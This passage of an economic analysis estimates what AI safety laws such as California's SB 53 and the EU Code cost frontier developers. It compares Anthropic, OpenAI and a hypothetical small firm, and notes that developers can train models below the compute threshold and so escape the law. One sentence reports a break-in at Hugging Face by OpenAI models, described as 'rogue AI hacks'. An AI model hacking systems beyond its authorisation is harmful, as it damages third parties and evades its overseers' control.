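The prospectus also discusses regulation, but mostly as a risk. According to Sacra, Anthropic warns that harmful behaviour by models could lead to restrictions, and that stronger safeguards can limit deployments or delay releases. Sacra's summary gives no figure for compliance costs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down its willingness to pay for safety because it wants to sound like a normal business. This is plausible, since a prospectus has to attract investors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its stated public purpose against its stockholders' interests, so it might pay for a good deal of safety work even without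 any AI law.

OpenAI's latest detailed figures are for 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites audited results that the writer Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion that year, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, uses Epoch AI data to estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, give about the same total. Sacra puts Anthropic's part at $65 billion in July, which would leave about $35 billion for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is rough because Todd gives $65 billion as Anthropic's figure for September.

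Annualised revenue is revenue from a short recent period scaled up to a year, so it exceeds actual sales at a growing company. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $80 billion at the end of October. If its fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50.2 billion. A year's compliance costs would be a 37% smaller share of the annualised figure than of the full-year figure.

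Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to groups with much larger and more profitable businesses, whose results appear in Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*

| Company | Period | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Sacra) | January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Loss of $1.26 billion |
| OpenAI (Cape Fear Advisors) | 2025 | $13.07 billion | Loss of $20.9 billion |
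| Alphabet, including Google DeepMind (Luu) | January–June 2026 | $230 billion | Profit of $80 billion |
| Meta (Luu) | January–June 2026 | $117 billion | Profit of $42 billion |

No public figures appear to separate research computing from customer computing at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceX) or Mistral, a smaller French developer. The calculations below therefore use a hypothetical small developer with revenue of $500 million, the point at which SB 53's main duties begin. The example is not an estimate for Mistral.

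### The final training run and all other computing

The final training run is the one that produces the released model. It accounts for a small part of a developer's computing. Its cost can be estimated from the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues calculated for GPT-4, which used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Scaling that up to 10^26 operations, and assuming that the computing a dollar buys grew by 38% a year for three years, gives:

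*$40 million × (10^26 ÷ 2.1 × 10^25) ÷ 1.38³ ≈ $72 million*

This covers only electricity and the value the hardware loses during the run. A company that needs capacity at short notice may pay much more. Anthropic blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing.

Even so, ten runs of this size would cost about $725 million, less than 4% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in nine months. The rest would have gone to uses such as serving customers, experiments, failed attempts and models it had not yet released.

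The percentage therefore depends heavily on the denominator. Tests for all four of the EU Code's main risks might cost about $1.6 million per model, based on the earlier test prices and staffing assumptions, or 2.2% of a $72 million training run. But testing six models at this price would cost $9.5 million, or 0.03% of the $28.7 billion that Anthropic will spend on computing in 2026 if its fourth quarter matches its third.

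### Training runs below California's threshold

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms, which lets a developer build a more capable model with the same amount of computing.

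If a training run was cheaper than outsiders thought, compliance takes up a larger share of its cost. But that share can grow by less than the drop in estimated operations suggests. Commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov revises his earlier guess that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. His new guess implies about a quarter as many operations but half as much hardware, because he now assumes a more precise number format in which each operation takes longer. If a run cost $50 million instead of $100 million (invented figures), $1.6 million of tests would be 3.2% of its cost instead of 1.6%.

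The Future Society's 2023 ratios are consistent with this, since they were higher for smaller models. None of this raises the dollar cost of compliance, and it barely affects the comparison with revenue, because Anthropic's sales do not depend on how many operations it used.

Kaplan's disclosure has a larger effect on coverage. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations includes later fine-tuning. According to backslashN, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the company's figure also includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts, so the two counts seem comparable. If so, most 2026 Claude models are not frontier models under California law, and Anthropic does not have to publish transparency reports for them.

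Nesov thinks that Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, probably exceeded the threshold of 10^26 operations and that Opus 5.5 did too, but this is a guess. Anthropic would still be a large frontier developer if it had trained only one model above the threshold, because its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion was far above $500 million. Its safety framework would cost the same, because a developer needs one however many of its models are above the threshold.

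A competitor could go further and keep all its models below 10^26 operations. SB 53 would then impose no duties on it, even if one of those models were among the best in the world. Kaplan's statement suggests that at least a developer with algorithms as good as Anthropic's could do this. The laws in New York and Illinois use nearly identical definitions, so they probably have the same gap.

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls outside SB 53 but under the EU's stricter duties, so a developer that sells it in both California and the EU still has to pay for European testing. Being outside SB 53 would save that developer little beyond some Californian paperwork. However, backslashN quotes Anthropic as saying that many of its models used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations, so some may be close to the European threshold too.

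The revenue test can also leave out a fast-growing company for a while, because SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer that earned $400 million in 2025 and $4 billion in 2026 would not become a large frontier developer until 2027. Anthropic's revenue grew even faster than that in 2026.

A developer may also need to test a model again when its pretraining, the first stage of training, has hardly changed. Radar Digital reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same result on Anthropic's measure of pretraining. Their scores on the company's capabilities index still rose from 130 to 133 to 140, mainly because of reinforcement learning. Each version could need its own evaluation, so the number of tests can grow faster than the number of large training runs.

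California may change its rules for other reasons. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had opposed. The Governor of California's November press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), announces next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. Kaplan's proposed industry limits would rely on tests of a finished model's abilities, with independent evaluators who have access to the developer's internal processes. A law that adopted this approach would close the gap below 10^26, but developers would have to test more models and give evaluators more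 access.

### Compliance as a share of revenue

The main costs fit into one formula:

*share of revenue = (F + n × V + s × I) ÷ R*

*F* is the firm's yearly fixed cost, *n* is the number of models it releases in a year, and *V* is the cost of testing each one. The safeguards add a percentage *s* to *I*, the yearly cost of computing for customers. *R* is yearly revenue.

In an invented example, *F* is $2 million, *V* is $5 million and *s* is 1%. A large developer releases six models, spends $20 billion on computing for customers and earns $50 billion. Its compliance costs are $232 million, or 0.46% of revenue. A small developer releases two models, spends $150 million on computing for customers and earns $500 million. Its compliance costs are $13.5 million, or 2.7% of revenue.

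Published figures can replace most of these inputs, although some of the staffing behind them is still invented:

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost, *F* | $0.1 million: Rinehart's lowest first-year estimate for the RAISE draft, at a lawyer's rate | $9.5 million: continuous outside audit, a round-the-clock response team and staff time for embedded assessors |
| Cost per model, *V* | $0.8 million: biology and cyber tests without an uplift study | $10.3 million: tests for all four EU risks and a 700-person uplift study |
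| Filter overhead, *s* | 1%: Anthropic's later classifiers | 1%, or 23.7% for its first classifiers |
| Computing for customers, *I* | One-third of all computing (assumed) | All computing |

The calculation assumes that Anthropic's fourth quarter of 2026 matches its third. It counts half of OpenAI's 2025 costs as computing because roughly half went to Microsoft. Some of those payments may have been for other things, and OpenAI also has other suppliers. The small developer spends the same share of its revenue on computing as Anthropic. The number of models is the same as in the invented example.

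| | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 | Small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $50.2 billion | $13.07 billion | $500 million |
| All computing | $28.7 billion | About $17 billion | $286 million |
| Models released | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| **Low case** | $100 million (0.20%) | $62 million (0.47%) | $2.7 million (0.53%) |
| **High case, 1% filter** | $358 million (0.71%) | $241 million (1.8%) | $33 million (6.6%) |
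| **High case, 23.7% filter** | $6.9 billion (13.7%) | $4.1 billion (31%) | $98 million (19.6%) |

The figures in the last row are too high for all of these companies because they assume that all computing serves customers and are based on a filter that Anthropic has already replaced. But even if only a third of Anthropic's computing served customers, the inefficient old filter would cost $2.3 billion a year, or 4.5% of revenue.

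The high cases with a 1% filter are also deliberately demanding, since they include a very large uplift study for every release. A large developer with an efficient filter would therefore probably pay well under 1% of its revenue for the items in the formula. The range for the small developer is much wider, and where the developer falls within it depends mainly on how it tests.

These amounts include the cost of work the companies would do without a law. They also assume that each company tests every model it releases, whether or not SB 53 covers it. If Anthropic tested only two of its six models, its low case would fall by about $3 million, which would hardly change the cost as a share of revenue.

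### Which costs dominate

Filters account for 95% of Anthropic's compliance costs in the low case and 80% in the high case with a 1% filter. For the small developer, tests account for about 60% of the total in both cases, because the cost of testing does not depend on how many customers use the model.

For a developer that releases two models a year and uses as much compute per dollar of revenue as Anthropic, the filter starts to cost more than testing at revenue of about $0.9 billion with the low inputs, or about $5.3 billion with the high inputs and a 1% filter. Developers below that range save the most by sharing or licensing tests, while those above it save more by making the filter more efficient.

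Developers adopted many of their filters before the laws required safeguards, so it is useful to leave them out:

| Without filters | Anthropic | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Low case | $4.9 million (0.01%) | $1.7 million (0.34%) |
| High case | $71 million (0.14%) | $30 million (6.0%) |

In both cases, the small developer now pays a share of revenue at least 35 times as large as Anthropic's. Filters narrow the gap because their cost rises with sales. The disadvantage for small companies comes from fixed costs and tests.

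Even the $71 million would hardly matter to the technology groups, at 0.02% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue of $403 billion and 0.04% of Meta's $201 billion. A $1 billion filter bill would add 0.25% and 0.5%. Most of this revenue comes from advertising rather than AI, though, and an AI team with its own budget may find the cost harder to absorb than its parent company would. SB 53's revenue test also covers the whole group, so a small AI team inside a very large company can be subject to the full duties.

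The formula has no separate term for protecting model weights. The $55 million a year in the earlier invented example would add a cost equal to 0.11% of Anthropic's revenue and 11% of the small developer's. It would be the small developer's largest cost by far, even in the high case with a 1% filter. The real figure could be much lower for a company with one data centre and few staff, but there is no public estimate, so the small developer's total is very uncertain.

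### Sales that safeguards put at risk

The formula also omits lost sales, which could exceed everything it includes, based on the prospectus. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms. By comparison, the low case is $100 million for a full year.

Not all of this is a cost of safety rules. The violations include breaches of commercial terms, and many may have had nothing to do with weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic also saves the computing capacity those customers would have used, and can sell it to others if capacity is short. But a developer with strict account monitoring turns away some paying customers, and the lost revenue does not appear in its compliance budget.

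Stricter data handling may also reduce sales. Mowshowitz lists Fable's data retention among the reasons for a weak third quarter, in which Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%. He also mentions unpopular models and stronger competition from OpenAI, and nobody has separated the effects.

Anthropic's sales averaged about $184 million a day in the third quarter. If a new model raised sales by 5% (a hypothetical figure), each day of delay in its release would postpone $9.2 million in sales. An 11-day delay would postpone sales about equal to the annual compliance cost in the low case. The lost profit would be smaller, because Anthropic would avoid the cost of serving those sales during the delay.

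### Companies that lose money

Revenue is a poor measure of what a loss-making company can afford, because the company has already spent all of it. In 2025, OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar it earned, so it had to cover any additional cost with money from investors or lenders, or by cutting other spending.

Profit is an unreliable basis for comparison because the result depends on how the company defines it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million but reported an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, which excludes share-based pay and some charitable contributions. In the high case with a 1% filter, compliance would cost about $90 million a quarter, equal to 16% of the operating loss or 3.5% of the adjusted profit. If the operating loss had been only $10 million, the same cost would be nine times the loss, even though the company would be in better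 financial health.

It is more useful to compare compliance costs with Anthropic's available funds and upcoming commitments. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and $69.8 billion of contractual commitments due over the next 12 months. The high case of $358 million is about 0.5% of those commitments. Anthropic would have far more reason to worry about whether revenue from customers will cover the cost of its data centres.

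Suppose the small developer also spends $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. It would then lose about $800 million a year, and $1 billion in cash would last it 15 months. Adding the $33 million from the high case would shorten that by about 18 days. If it also had to spend $55 million on security, it would lose about six weeks in total. The lost time could matter a great deal if the company needs to release its next model before it can raise more money, but if the company failed, these costs would probably not be the main reason.

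The small developer would also find it harder to pass the cost on to customers. To cover the high case without selling more, it would have to raise prices by 6.6%, compared with 0.7% for Anthropic. But prices have been falling. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, more than the high case with a 1% filter would cost it in a year. A small competitor may have to match such cuts while spending a much larger share of its revenue on tests.

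The burden looks worst for an early-stage company with little revenue. SB 53 exempts such a company from its main duties, but the EU's rules for models with systemic risk have no minimum revenue. Even without any filter or security costs, a startup with $20 million in revenue that releases one model above 10^25 operations would pay $0.9 million with the low inputs (4.5% of revenue) and $19.8 million with the high ones (99%). The final training run for a model at that threshold might cost only about $7 million, so more companies of this size could reach it. The EU's simpler procedures for small firms would reduce the bill, and investors may care more about the startup's future sales than its current ones, but it would still need the money before the model earned anything.
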